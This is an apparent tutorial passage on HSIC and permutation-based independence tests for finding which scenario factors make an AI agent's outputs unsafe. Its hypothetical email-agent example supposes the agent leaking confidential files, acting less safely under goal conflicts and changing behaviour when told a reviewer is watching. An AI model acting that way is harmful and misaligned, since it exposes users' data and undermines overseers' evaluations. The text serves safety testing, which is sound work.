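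The text had changed, so the Hamming test's result was wrong only for the question Wang and colleagues were asking. A tester who screens raw transcripts will have the same problem, because a factor that makes the agent more formal will produce a strong result even if the agent's actions stay the same.

Raw transcripts can also make a dangerous factor harder to detect. Suppose a goal conflict raises the unsafe rate from 4% to 12% but otherwise leaves the transcripts unchanged. The average features of transcripts with and without the conflict then differ by only 0.08 times the difference between unsafe and safe transcripts, so the squared MMD is only 0.0064 times as large as it is between unsafe and safe transcripts. Ordinary variation in wording can easily hide a difference this small. A label or a summary of actions is the better output if the tester already knows which behaviour matters,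 while raw text is more useful for finding changes nobody thought to label.

A tester can also combine kernels for different parts of the transcript. Adding two kernels adds their HSIC values, so the total is positive if either part depends on the factor. The kernel with the larger values will dominate the total unless the tester first puts both on a common scale. Multiplying kernels makes two transcripts similar only if they are similar in every part, so the test can detect changes in how the parts relate to each other. But a product of many numbers below 1 is close to 0, so multiplying too many kernels brings the Gram matrix back towards the identity.

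### Testing many kernels at once

Trying several kernels and reporting the one with the lowest p-value inflates the false-alarm rate. For a factor with no influence, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests with similar kernels tend to give similar results, so the real rate is lower, but still above 5%. The rate also rises if a tester reads the transcripts, notices what seems to differ when there is a goal conflict, designs a summary around that difference, and tests it on the same runs.

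The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of kernels. Ten kernels would each get a level of 0.5%. This is stricter than necessary when the tests tend to raise false alarms together. Albert and colleagues, who include Meynaoui and Marrel, developed an *aggregated test* that takes the overlap into account:

1. Shuffle the outputs many times and compute HSIC for every bandwidth each time. For any individual level u, this gives a threshold for each bandwidth.
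2. Shuffle again and count how often at least one bandwidth exceeds its threshold.
3. Find the largest u for which this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles.
4. Reject independence if the real data exceed any of the thresholds for that u.

In their simulations with 200 samples, they started with the standard deviation as the bandwidth and halved it up to six times, giving seven bandwidths. They compared the aggregated test with six others, including HSIC with a single bandwidth and distance covariance. No test was best on every example, and only the aggregated test and one based on mutual information were competitive on all of them.

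*A Unified View of Optimal Kernel Hypothesis Testing* (Schrab, 2025) describes a common collection of Gaussian and Laplace kernels with ten bandwidths each. The tester has to fix the collection in advance or choose it in a way that shuffling the outputs can't affect. The median rule meets this condition because shuffling the outputs doesn't change the distances between the factor's values. Picking the bandwidth with the highest HSIC meets it only if the tester repeats the choice for every shuffle.

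Adding kernels doesn't always help. In *DUAL*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that some random sets of 5 kernels had more power than the full set of 20 on a standard benchmark for comparing two samples. Kernels that detect the same pattern add little, and weak ones add noise. *DUAL* also cites earlier experiments in which going from 10 kernels to 1,000 brought no gain.

### Learning a kernel from separate runs

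A tester can also learn a kernel from one set of runs and use it in an independence test on another set. The false-alarm rate stays at the chosen level because the test runs played no part in choosing the kernel. Jitkrittum, Szabó and Gretton (2016), in *An Adaptive Test of Independence with Analytic Kernel Embeddings*, split the data this way to choose a small set of features that maximised a lower bound on the test's power. Their test was much faster than the standard HSIC test on large samples and performed about as well on real data.

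*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* trains neural networks to produce the features. Training maximises the estimated HSIC divided by its standard deviation, which largely determines the test's power in large samples. The final kernel also includes a small share of a Gaussian kernel on the raw data, which keeps it characteristic even if the networks learn nothing useful. The learned kernels needed fewer test samples than the alternatives when training data was plentiful. On small datasets, the median-bandwidth and aggregated tests beat some of the learned ones because they could use every sample for testing.

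Zhou and colleagues learn several kernels at once, with an objective that favors kernels that detect different patterns. Their test keeps only the components that point in the same direction in the training and test data, and applies the same selection to the simulated null data to keep the false positive rate at the chosen level. It had more power than the aggregated HSIC test on particle-physics data and two image datasets, none of which resembles agent transcripts.

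For the email agent, splitting the 400 runs in half would leave only 200 for the test, and the other half would contain about 16 unsafe outputs, which is very few for training a neural network. It would be better to train on runs the tester doesn't need for the test, such as pilot runs or transcripts from an earlier version of the agent. If there are none, an aggregated test with a modest number of kernels is the safer choice.

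## Defining the unsafe output as the variable to test

A screening test on raw transcripts can flag a factor that changes only the agent's style. More runs won't correct this, because the transcripts do depend on that factor.

Testing the whole output can also hide a factor that matters. *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (Spagnol, Le Riche and Da Veiga, 2018) gives the example of (X₁ − 1)² + 2(2X₂² − X₁)², with both inputs between −10 and 10. Nearly all the variance comes from X₂, so an engineer might fix X₁ at 0, but the function reaches its minimum only when X₁ is 1. The tester therefore has to choose an output variable that reflects the outcome of interest.

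### Target and conditional analysis

Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguish two kinds of analysis for a critical event, such as a reactor overheating. *Target analysis* measures how much an input affects whether the event occurs. *Conditional analysis* measures how much the input affects the output within the runs where the event occurs. For the email agent, target analysis would show whether a goal conflict changes the chance of an unsafe output. Conditional analysis would use only the 32 unsafe runs to show whether a goal conflict affects the kind or severity of the harm.

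The inputs that determine whether a failure occurs can be completely different from those that drive the output's variation among failures. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (2019) gives an example in which the output is X₁, plus |X₂| if X₁ is above 3, and a failure is any output above 3. The inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variances 1 and 5. A failure happens exactly when X₁ is above 3, so X₂ has no influence on whether the system fails. But among the failures, X₂ accounts for about 96% of the output's variance.

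Target HSIC is the HSIC between a factor and a 0/1 variable for whether the output is unsafe. Conditional HSIC, in its simplest form, is ordinary HSIC computed on only the unsafe runs. According to OpenTURNS, conditional HSIC has no unbiased estimator, which is a problem when there are few unsafe runs. With 32 unsafe runs, a two-valued factor that had no effect on which of two kinds of harm occurred would still have an average normalised HSIC of about 0.03.

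Raguet and Marrel point out another difficulty with conditional analysis, which is that factors that are independent over all runs are usually dependent among the critical ones. Suppose that the agent is unsafe whenever there is a goal conflict, a forged email from an attacker, or both, and that the harm is severe only if there is a forged email. Each factor is present in half of all runs, independently of the other. Among the unsafe runs, half of those with a goal conflict are severe, while all of those without one are severe because they must contain a forged email. Goal conflict therefore seems to make the harm milder, although it has no effect on severity. The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing runs that match on whether there is a forged email.

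### Tests on known functions

Raguet and Marrel tried both analyses on two functions, with 100 samples of 1,000 runs each. The critical event was an output in the top 10%.

| Function | Whole output | Target | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of N (standard normal) and U (uniform from 0 to 1) | N far ahead | N ahead by less | U ahead |
| Ishigami | X₁ first; order of X₂ and X₃ varies by measure | X₁ and X₃ similar, X₂ far behind | X₃ first |

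In the first function, N can fall far below 0 and lower the output, so N has more influence overall. The output is critical only if both inputs exceed 0.62. U is then between 0.62 and 1, while N has no upper limit, so U is more often the smaller of the two and determines the output.

The second function gives less support to target HSIC, whose results there were close to those of ordinary HSIC. Raguet and Marrel slightly preferred mutual information for this function. The ranking also depends on the threshold. X₁ and X₃ came out about equal at Raguet and Marrel's threshold of 6.31, but X₃ came first at Da Veiga's threshold of 10 on the same function. A tester should therefore define "unsafe" before looking at the results.

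Marrel and Chabridon (2021) developed these tools further in *Statistical developments for target and conditional sensitivity analysis* and applied them to a simulated severe reactor accident. They found that Sobol' indices had practical limitations for both target and conditional analysis, and that HSIC gave better results.

### Target HSIC in the ICSCREAM method

The reactor accident study described earlier, which had 96 inputs, used a procedure called ICSCREAM. Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon (2021), in *The ICSCREAM methodology*, designed it to find the accident conditions most likely to cause dangerous temperatures. They set the threshold at 673 °C, which 10% of the runs exceeded. They then tested each input twice, using HSIC to test for dependence between the input and the temperature, and target HSIC to test for dependence between the input and exceeding the threshold. After combining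 the two results, they put inputs with a p-value below 5% in a main group and those between 5% and 10% in a secondary group. The fast approximation of the simulator modelled the main group in detail and the secondary group more coarsely, and treated the remaining inputs as noise.

Marrel lists 18 inputs that passed the ordinary test and 19 that passed the target test, with 14 on both lists. Two inputs, the residual power and a law describing how the pumps degrade, were very influential only in the target test.

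The approximation then gave the probability of exceeding 673 °C for each combination of break size and pump stopping time. The probability peaked at 55%, for a 3.57-inch break and pumps that stopped after about 908 seconds. Both values are near the middle of their ranges, so testing only the extremes would have missed the worst case.

A second accident study had 97 inputs and 1,000 runs. About 16 inputs had p-values of zero in every test, so p-values could not be used to rank them. The tests detected only two of the ten inputs that described the accident scenario.

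Marrel and colleagues also tried the method on a formula with 20 inputs, 15 of which affect the output. With 200 runs, the ordinary test detected the five main inputs, and the target test added a sixth, which explains only about 0.3% of the variance. Both tests missed another input that explains six times as much, so the extra detection was probably luck, since weak inputs can pass or fail by chance at this sample size.

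These studies set the threshold at the top 10% of outputs, which guarantees a base rate of 10%. An AI tester usually can't choose the base rate this way. If "unsafe" means leaking a confidential file, for example, the base rate depends on how often the agent leaks one.

### HSIC with a 0/1 label

With a 0/1 label, HSIC compares the factor's distribution in unsafe runs with its distribution in safe runs. Let p be the base rate of unsafe runs, φ(X) the factor's features, and μ₁ and μ₀ the averages of those features in unsafe and safe runs. The average over all runs is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀.

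The equality kernel gives the label two features: one is 1 for unsafe runs and the other is 1 for safe runs. The covariance of φ(X) with the first is

pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The second feature is 1 minus the first, so its covariance is the same with the opposite sign. Adding the squares gives

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

The last term is the squared MMD between the factor's distributions in unsafe and safe runs. For the email agent, 24 of the 32 unsafe runs (75%) had a goal conflict, compared with 176 of the 368 safe runs (47.8%). With an equality kernel on the factor, the squared MMD is 2 × 0.272² = 0.148. Multiplying by 2 × 0.08² × 0.92² = 0.0108 gives 0.0016, as before.

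*Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022) uses a different formula, p² times the squared MMD between the factor's distribution in critical runs and its distribution in all runs. For goal conflict, this gives 0.0008, exactly half the earlier value. The formula has no separate (1 − p)² because the comparison with all runs already includes it, since μ₁ differs from the overall average by (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). The missing factor of 2 corresponds to a label kernel with one feature instead of two.

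The difference between the two formulas does not affect a test. Any kernel that distinguishes 0 from 1 gives the same HSIC up to a constant, which cancels in normalised HSIC and in a permutation test. A tester with a 0/1 label therefore only has to choose a kernel for the factor.

By the formula, HSIC also depends on the base rate. For the same squared MMD, HSIC is about 55 times smaller at a base rate of 1% than at 8%. Normalising removes only one of the two factors of p(1 − p), so normalised HSIC is still about seven times smaller. This doesn't affect the ranking of input factors within one experiment, because they share the same base rate, but it does matter when comparing scores between experiments.

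### The link to the chi-squared test

For a two-valued factor and a 0/1 label, the HSIC test is the same as a much older one. Pearson's chi-squared statistic takes the difference between the observed and expected count in each cell, squares it, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Let c be the covariance between factor and label, q the share of runs with the factor, and n the number of runs. Every cell differs from its expected count by nc, so

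χ² = nc² · [1/q + 1/(1 − q)] · [1/p + 1/(1 − p)] = nc² / [q(1 − q)p(1 − p)]

With equality kernels, HSIC is 4c². The HSIC of the factor with itself is 4q²(1 − q)², and that of the label with itself is 4p²(1 − p)². Normalised HSIC is therefore

R² = 4c² / [2q(1 − q) · 2p(1 − p)] = c² / [q(1 − q)p(1 − p)]

and χ² = nR².

For goal conflict, the covariance of 0.02 and HSIC of 0.0016 give a normalised HSIC (R²) of 0.0217. Multiplying the unrounded R² by 400 gives a chi-squared of 8.70.

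The expected counts give the same result, 64/16 + 64/184 + 64/16 + 64/184 = 8.70. The chi-squared table gives a p-value of about 0.003. The earlier p-value of 0.005 is slightly higher because it came from exact counts, while the table uses a smooth approximation. If the tester shuffles the labels for both statistics, the p-values are identical.

For a two-valued factor and a yes-or-no label, HSIC therefore adds nothing to a chi-squared test. For a factor with many categories, the tests can differ if some categories are rare, because chi-squared divides by the expected count and HSIC with the equality kernel doesn't. OpenTURNS recommends a kernel for categories that equals 1/n_z for two runs in the same category and 0 otherwise, where n_z is the number of runs in that category. With this kernel on both variables, the V-statistic equals χ²/n³, so the test is the chi-squared test.

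### Graded scores and near misses

Suppose a judge scores each run for harm from 0 to 10 and the tester counts 7 or more as unsafe. A 6 and a 0 then get the same 0/1 label, which wastes information when few runs reach 7.

The tester could use the full score instead, but HSIC would then respond to a change from 0 to 2 that has no bearing on safety, and it would depend on how the judge spaces the scores. Spagnol and colleagues prefer a 0/1 variable partly because stretching or compressing the score scale doesn't change it. They advise against keeping the score for critical runs and setting all others to 0, because the 0 is arbitrary and the result mixes target and conditional analysis. When they did this to X₁ + 2X₂, which has no interaction between its inputs, the Sobol' indices showed one.

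A *weight function* is a compromise. It gives unsafe runs a weight of 1 and other runs a weight that falls with their distance d from the threshold:

w = exp(−d/s)

The scale s controls how quickly the weight falls. With s = 1, a score of 6 gets a weight of 0.37, a score of 5 gets 0.14, and a score of 0 gets less than 0.001. The tester then computes HSIC between the factor and w.

The evidence for smoothing with weight functions is mixed. In Raguet and Marrel's first example, smoothing made the target measures less variable, but they couldn't tell whether the estimates had improved or had only moved towards those for the whole output. Smoothing brought little benefit to target analysis of the Ishigami function, and made mutual information fail completely. It improved the precision of conditional analysis in both examples. Marrel and Chabridon later reached a more favourable conclusion about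 smoothing from their own tests.

A tester who uses a weight function assumes that whatever causes near misses also causes unsafe outputs, which may not be true of an AI agent. Suppose that telling the agent a human will review its actions makes it more likely to propose a leak and then ask for permission, which scores 6. The tester does 200 runs with the reviewer and 200 without, and 16 runs in each group are unsafe. But 60 runs with the reviewer score 6, compared with 20 without, and the remaining safe runs score 0. The average weight is 0.19 with the reviewer and 0.12 without, so the weighted test will probably flag the reviewer even though the unsafe rate is 8% in both groups. The tester should also report the unsafe rates, and read some of the near misses if only the weighted test finds an effect.

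### Errors by the judge

The label comes from a human or an AI model, and either can be wrong. Suppose the judge catches a share a of the unsafe runs and wrongly flags a share b of the safe ones, whatever the value of the factor. The covariance between factor and label is then multiplied by a − b, and HSIC by (a − b)². Here are the expected results for goal conflict:

| Judge | Flagged with conflict | Flagged without | χ² | p-value |
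|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 24 | 8 | 8.70 | 0.003 |
| Misses 20% of unsafe runs | 19.2 | 6.4 | 6.84 | 0.009 |
| Wrongly flags 5% of safe runs | 32.8 | 17.6 | 5.24 | 0.022 |
| Makes both errors | 28 | 16 | 3.68 | 0.055 |

With both kinds of error, goal conflict no longer passes the test at the 5% level. Wrongly flagging 5% of safe runs weakens the result more than missing 20% of unsafe ones, because there are 368 safe runs and only 32 unsafe ones. When unsafe outputs are rare, a judge that rarely flags safe outputs is usually better than one that catches every unsafe output. These errors don't create a dependence where there was none.

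Judge errors that vary with a factor can make it look as if the factor affects the agent's safety when it doesn't. Suppose half of the scenarios mention a confidential file, which has no effect on the agent, so each group of 200 runs contains 16 unsafe ones. The judge flags all of these, but the word "confidential" makes it more likely to flag safe runs too, so it wrongly flags 20 in that group and 4 in the other. The totals are 36 and 20, which give a chi-squared of 5.32 and a p-value of about 0.02. More runs would make the false result look more certain, because the test correctly detects that the factor affects the judge's label.

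The remedy is to audit the labels separately for each value of the factor. A single error rate for all runs would be 6% here, which sounds acceptable but hides the difference between the groups. A careful reviewer could reread all 56 flagged runs and find that 16 in each group were really unsafe, so the apparent effect would disappear. If possible, the reviewer should see only the agent's actions, without the part of the scenario that reveals the factor.

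Missed unsafe runs are harder to find because they are scattered among the 344 runs that the judge passed. The tester can check a random sample from each group, but finding no unsafe runs in it is only weak evidence that the judge missed none. If 8 of the 164 unflagged runs in the "confidential" group were unsafe, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Those 8 would be half as many as the 16 that the judge caught, so the tester should check more of the unflagged runs before relying on a small difference between groups.

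## The independence tests and their error rates

Once the labels are settled, the tester computes HSIC for each factor and decides which values are too large to be due to chance. The cut-off can't be zero, because the standard estimate is a sum of squares and is positive unless the counts exactly match what independence predicts. If a factor has no influence and is present in half of the email agent's runs, the estimate is zero only when 16 of the 32 unsafe runs have the factor and 16 don't, which happens about 15% of the time. The unbiased estimate also needs a cut-off above zero, because it can still be positive by chance.

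### The distribution under independence

When factor and label are independent, each entry of the estimated cross-covariance matrix is an average of n terms that fluctuates around zero, and with many runs it is approximately normal. HSIC adds up the squares of the entries. The square of a standard normal variable has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so for large n, the estimate multiplied by n behaves like a weighted sum of chi-squared variables:

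n · HSIC ≈ Σᵣ Σₛ λᵣ ρₛ Zᵣₛ²

The Zᵣₛ are independent standard normal variables. The weights λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the factor's features along perpendicular directions in feature space, and ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the corresponding variances for the label. *A fast and accurate kernel-based independence test* (Zhang and Zhu, 2023) gives a short proof for bounded kernels.

With equality kernels, goal conflict and the unsafe label each vary in one direction. The variances are λ = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and ρ = 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.147, so the only weight is their product, 0.0736. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases, so the cut-off for HSIC is 3.84 × 0.0736 / 400, or about 0.0007. Goal conflict has an HSIC of 0.0016, well above the cut-off.

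With a Gaussian kernel on context length, the null distribution has infinitely many weights, which depend on the bandwidth and the distribution of lengths. No printed table can cover every case, so the tester has to approximate the null distribution or use a test that doesn't need it.

### Gamma, spectral and moment-matched approximations

The *gamma approximation* replaces the weighted sum with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. If every value has a similarity of 1 to itself, the mean under independence is (1 − a)(1 − b)/n, where a is the average similarity between the factor values of two different runs and b is the average similarity between their outputs. For goal conflict this is 0.5 × 0.147 / 400, or about 0.0002. The variance formula is longer but also uses only the two Gram matrices. With a single weight, the gamma distribution matches the limiting distribution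 exactly, because a rescaled chi-squared distribution is itself a gamma distribution. With many unequal weights it is a rule of thumb, and it can be inaccurate in the upper tail, which is used to compute the p-values.

The *spectral approximation* estimates the weights. The tester computes the eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrices HKH and HLH, multiplies each eigenvalue of one by each eigenvalue of the other, and divides by n². These products replace λᵣρₛ in the formula above, and a computer draws the normal variables many times to simulate the distribution. (The formula in De Lozzo and Marrel's article lacks the squares on the normal variables, and without them the sum would average zero.)

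Zhang and Zhu approximate the weighted sum by β₀ + β₁χ²_d, a shifted and scaled chi-squared variable. They choose β₀, β₁ and the degrees of freedom d to match the sum's mean and variance and also its third central moment, which captures how lopsided the distribution is. The computing time grows as n³, compared with n² for the gamma approximation.

### The permutation test

The permutation test needs no formula for the distribution, because it gets its comparison values by shuffling the labels.

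1. Compute HSIC between the factor and the labels.
2. Shuffle the labels at random among the runs, leave the factor's values in place, and compute HSIC again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B shuffled values.
4. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original, and call this number Z.
5. Compute p = (1 + Z)/(B + 1), and reject independence if p is no larger than the level.

In the earlier example with four runs, factor and label matched perfectly and HSIC was 1/4. Two of the six possible label arrangements give that value, so even a perfect match has a p-value of about 1/3. For goal conflict, 0.5% of all shuffles give a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 8. With 999 shuffles, about 5 would be that lopsided (Z ≈ 5), so p would be about 0.006.

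If factor and label are independent and the runs are i.i.d., the test rejects with probability at most α. This is because, given the factor's values and the set of labels, every ordering of the labels is equally likely, so the observed ordering is itself a random shuffle, like the other B. If ties are broken at random, the original HSIC is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to B + 1. A p-value of at most α requires it to be among the top α(B + 1) values, which has probability at most α. Step 4 instead counts every tie against the original, which can only raise the p-value.

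This argument doesn't depend on the number of runs or any property of HSIC, so the level holds for 20 runs as well as for 20,000. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz, 2020) gives a proof of this kind that allows ties. An earlier proof for randomly drawn shuffles assumed continuous data, which would exclude a 0/1 label. The argument does require that shuffling leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Whether this is true depends on how the tester sampled the runs.

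### Leaving out the ones, or the ties

Some versions of the test compute the p-value as Z/B, which can be exactly zero and so pass any threshold. With B = 100, a factor with no influence has a 1 in 101 chance of getting a zero. If none of 12 factors matters and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets a zero is 11%, and no correction for multiple testing can remove it.

Ignoring ties raises the false-alarm rate more when the label is 0/1, because HSIC can then take only a few values. With 32 unsafe runs, the correct test at the 5% level rejects for a split of 22 to 10 or more uneven, which happens by chance 4.1% of the time. If the tester counts only shuffled values strictly larger than the original, the test also rejects at 21 to 11, and the false-alarm rate rises to 9.6%. The p-value for goal conflict would drop from 0.005 to 0.0014. Rounding errors can have a similar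 effect, because two values that should be equal may differ in the last digit. The code should therefore treat nearly equal values as ties.

De Lozzo and Marrel use Z/B and count only strictly larger values. They also draw the outputs with replacement instead of shuffling them, so the number of unsafe labels would vary between resamples. The proof above doesn't cover this version. It caused no visible problems in their simulations, where the output was continuous and ties were not an issue, but it is a poor choice for rare 0/1 labels.

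### Consistency and the number of shuffles

A test is *consistent* if its power approaches 100% as the number of runs, n, grows, whatever the form of the dependence. Rindt and colleagues proved in 2020 that the HSIC permutation test is consistent, which had been an open question. As n grows, shuffled data increasingly resemble independent data, so their HSIC values shrink towards zero. With characteristic kernels, the HSIC of the real data approaches a positive number if there is any dependence, and it eventually exceeds nearly all the shuffled values. The proof covers bounded kernels and requires only B ≥ 1/α − 1 shuffles, which means at least 19 at the 5% level. It does not establish how many runs are needed to detect a particular effect.

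Nineteen shuffles are too few in practice because the result depends heavily on which shuffles the computer draws. Suppose the p-value over all possible shuffles is 0.03. A test with 19 shuffles rejects only if none of them reaches the original value, which happens 56% of the time, while a test with 999 shuffles almost always rejects. Two testers with the same 400 runs could disagree when B is small. Rindt and colleagues found in one simulation with 100 samples that average power was nearly the same for every B they tried, so the main gain from more shuffles is a stable p-value. They calculate that about 23,000 shuffles are enough to estimate any p-value up to 0.10 to within 0.005, with 99% confidence.

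The tester should fix B and the random seed in advance, because repeating a borderline test with new shuffles until it passes would raise the false-alarm rate.

### How the tests compare in simulations

De Lozzo and Marrel compared the gamma, spectral and resampling tests on a function with 5 influential inputs, repeating each experiment 1,000 times at the 5% level. The table shows the results for HSIC when the function also had 50 uninfluential inputs. Each cell gives the share of uninfluential inputs that the test flagged, then the share of influential inputs that it flagged.

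| Runs | Gamma | Spectral | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5%, 21.1% | 3.8%, 13.6% | 5.0%, 16.2% |
| 25 | 5.8%, 40.4% | 4.6%, 37.5% | 5.0%, 38.7% |
| 50 | 5.3%, 71.5% | 4.7%, 70.1% | 4.9%, 70.4% |
| 100 | 5.4%, 95.9% | 5.1%, 95.7% | 5.0%, 95.8% |
| 200 | 5.2%, 100% | 4.9%, 100% | 5.0%, 100% |

With 50 or more runs, the choice of test makes little difference. With 10 runs, the gamma test detects more dependencies, but it also raises 1.5 times as many false alarms as it should.

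Distance correlation was more powerful than HSIC on this function, detecting 89% of the influential inputs against 70% for HSIC with resampling and 50 runs. De Lozzo and Marrel recommend it whenever inputs and outputs are numbers or vectors, but that advice rests mostly on one function. In their comparison of the indices, distance correlation also gave more weight to steady trends, while HSIC gave more to effects that change direction.

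These inputs and outputs were single numbers. Zhang and Zhu tested vectors on 10,000 simulated datasets per setting, and the gamma approximation failed. The table shows how often each test rejected independence at the 5% level.

| Data | Permutation | Gamma | Three moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2 dimensions, 100 samples | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Independent, 20 dimensions, 100 samples | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
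| Independent, 20 dimensions, 500 samples | 4.6% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Dependent, 50 dimensions, 50 samples | 95.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

In the last row, the permutation test detects the dependence nearly every time, and the gamma test never does. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so a tester who ran a gamma test on embedded transcripts could conclude that no factor had any effect on the agent. The three-moment test does not have this problem, although with 30 samples it raised false alarms in up to 7.1% of cases.

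### Which p-value to ask the software for

De Lozzo and Marrel recommend resampling for small samples, the spectral test for medium ones, and the asymptotic tests for large ones. OpenTURNS offers both permutation and gamma p-values. The simulations support using the gamma p-value for single numbers with at least 50 runs, but not for embeddings. None of the simulations used a rare 0/1 output, for which a smooth approximation is less reliable at strict thresholds. For goal conflict, the large-sample p-value is 0.003 and the permutation p-value is 0.005, so only the large-sample p-value falls below a threshold of 0.0042 (5% divided by 12 factors).

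The permutation test should be the default for a few hundred runs. Approximations such as the gamma test are usually chosen for speed, which matters little at this scale. In Zhang and Zhu's timings, a permutation test with 200 shuffles of 500 four-dimensional samples took about 83 seconds, and the gamma test took less than a tenth of a second. Twelve of these permutation tests would take about 17 minutes, far less than running an AI agent hundreds of times. The test is faster if the program computes the Gram matrices once and reorders one of them for each shuffle. With 400 runs, 10,000 shuffles then take about 1.6 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

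### Faster tests for large samples

Testing becomes slow with tens of thousands of runs, or when a tester repeats the procedure for many kernels and outputs. Several methods save time, but each has a drawback.

A *sequential* permutation test stops shuffling once the result is clear. For example, it can stop as soon as 10 shuffled values are at least as large as the original, and take 10 divided by the number of shuffles so far as the p-value. A factor with a p-value around 0.5 then needs about 20 shuffles, whereas goal conflict would need about 2,000. Most of the time saved comes from factors that clearly have no detectable effect. The p-value is less precise, with a typical error of about 30% under this rule, and the tester has to choose the stopping rule beforehand. Each shuffle still takes as much computation as before, as Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025) point out in *Cheap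 Permutation Testing*.

*Cross-HSIC* needs no shuffles. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test*, split the runs into two halves and estimate the cross-covariance operator from each half. Their statistic is the inner product of the two estimates divided by its estimated standard deviation. If factor and label are independent, the two estimates point in unrelated directions, and for large samples the statistic is approximately standard normal. The tester rejects independence at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 1.645.

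This test has less power because each estimate uses only half the data. Shekhar and colleagues put the loss at a factor of about √2 in their experiments, which would reduce a power of 80% to about 57%. That factor can't hold everywhere, since both tests approach full power with enough runs. The level is also only approximate, although it was close to 5% in their simulations with 100 samples or more.

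They give one case in which the normal approximation fails, when both variables are 0/1 events so rare that the expected number of times both occur stays small however large the sample is. This case is a problem for AI testing. Suppose that a trigger phrase appears in 8% of the email agent's scenarios and 8% of runs are unsafe. If the two are independent, each 200-run half would contain on average only about 1.3 unsafe runs with the phrase, which is too few for a normal approximation.

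Binned permutations keep the exact level. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues divide the runs into s bins of equal size and pair up the bins. For each arrangement, they toss a coin for every pair to decide whether its two bins swap outputs. Runs in the same bin always move together, so the program can add up the kernel values once for each combination of bins. Every further arrangement then takes about s² operations instead of n².

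In an experiment by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues with two ten-dimensional normal variables, 64 to 128 bins nearly matched the power of the corresponding unbinned test and were about 15 times faster. Binning was about as fast as cross-HSIC and more powerful. However, it limits the number of distinct arrangements. With 8 bins there are only 16, so no p-value could be much below 1/16. They prove that even a very small, fixed number of bins gives the best possible rate of improvement as the sample grows, but this result ignores constant factors, so the experiments are a better guide to choosing s. For the email agent, 100 bins would hold four runs each and save a few seconds.

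### Testing 12 factors at once

Testing many factors raises the false-alarm rate, just as trying many kernels does. If none of the 12 factors matters and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

More runs don't reduce the number of false positives. In De Lozzo and Marrel's experiment with 55 inputs, the resampling test for HSIC found every influential input at 200 runs, but classified all 55 inputs correctly in only 7% of repeats. That is close to the 8% (0.95⁵⁰) expected when 50 uninfluential inputs are each tested at the 5% level. The large-sample test for distance correlation classified all 55 correctly in 48% of repeats, because it flagged only 1.4% of uninfluential inputs instead of 5%. A stricter threshold would have improved the HSIC result in the same way.

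To set stricter thresholds, the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures first sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Suppose the email agent's 12 factors give the results below, and the six factors not shown have p-values above 0.1.

| Rank | Factor | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Context length | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | Goal conflict | 0.0050 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
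| 3 | Urgency | 0.0075 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | System prompt | 0.0180 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | Earlier warnings | 0.0200 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | Stakes | 0.0400 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 |

Holm's procedure compares the i-th smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05/(13 − i), starting with the smallest and stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-value for context length is below its threshold, but the one for goal conflict is slightly above, so the procedure flags only context length. This strictness keeps the chance of any false alarm among the 12 tests at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

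The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for rank i is 0.05 × i/12. The tester finds the lowest row whose p-value is within its threshold, then flags that factor and every factor above it. Here that is row 5, so the procedure flags five factors, including the system prompt, even though its p-value is above the threshold for row 4. Testing each factor separately at 5% would also have flagged the stakes.

Benjamini-Hochberg controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false alarms among the flagged factors, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. It keeps this rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent. The email agent's tests meet this condition if the tester uses separate shuffles for each factor, because the factors vary independently and one with no influence gives no information about the others. If the tests might depend on each other arbitrarily, the tester can divide the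 thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1, in which case only context length would pass.

Benjamini-Hochberg makes more sense when the tester is choosing factors for closer study, because a false alarm wastes some runs, while a miss may leave a danger unexamined. Holm suits a published statement that a particular factor makes the agent less safe. Either procedure has to include every test the tester ran, which comes to 24 if each factor is tested against both the unsafe label and a severity score.

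The number of shuffles limits which factors these procedures can flag, because the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). With 199 shuffles it is 0.005, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0042 for 12 factors, so no factor could pass however strong its effect. Holm needs at least 239 shuffles for 12 factors and 1,999 for 100. Benjamini-Hochberg could still flag several factors together with 199 shuffles, but never one factor alone, because its first threshold is also 0.0042. With 9,999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, well below that threshold.

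### When a test doesn't reject

De Lozzo and Marrel's algorithm accepts independence if the p-value is above the significance level. This rule is convenient for deciding which inputs to leave out of a model, but a high p-value doesn't show that an input has no influence. In their simulations with 25 runs, the HSIC resampling test missed each influential input about 61% of the time.

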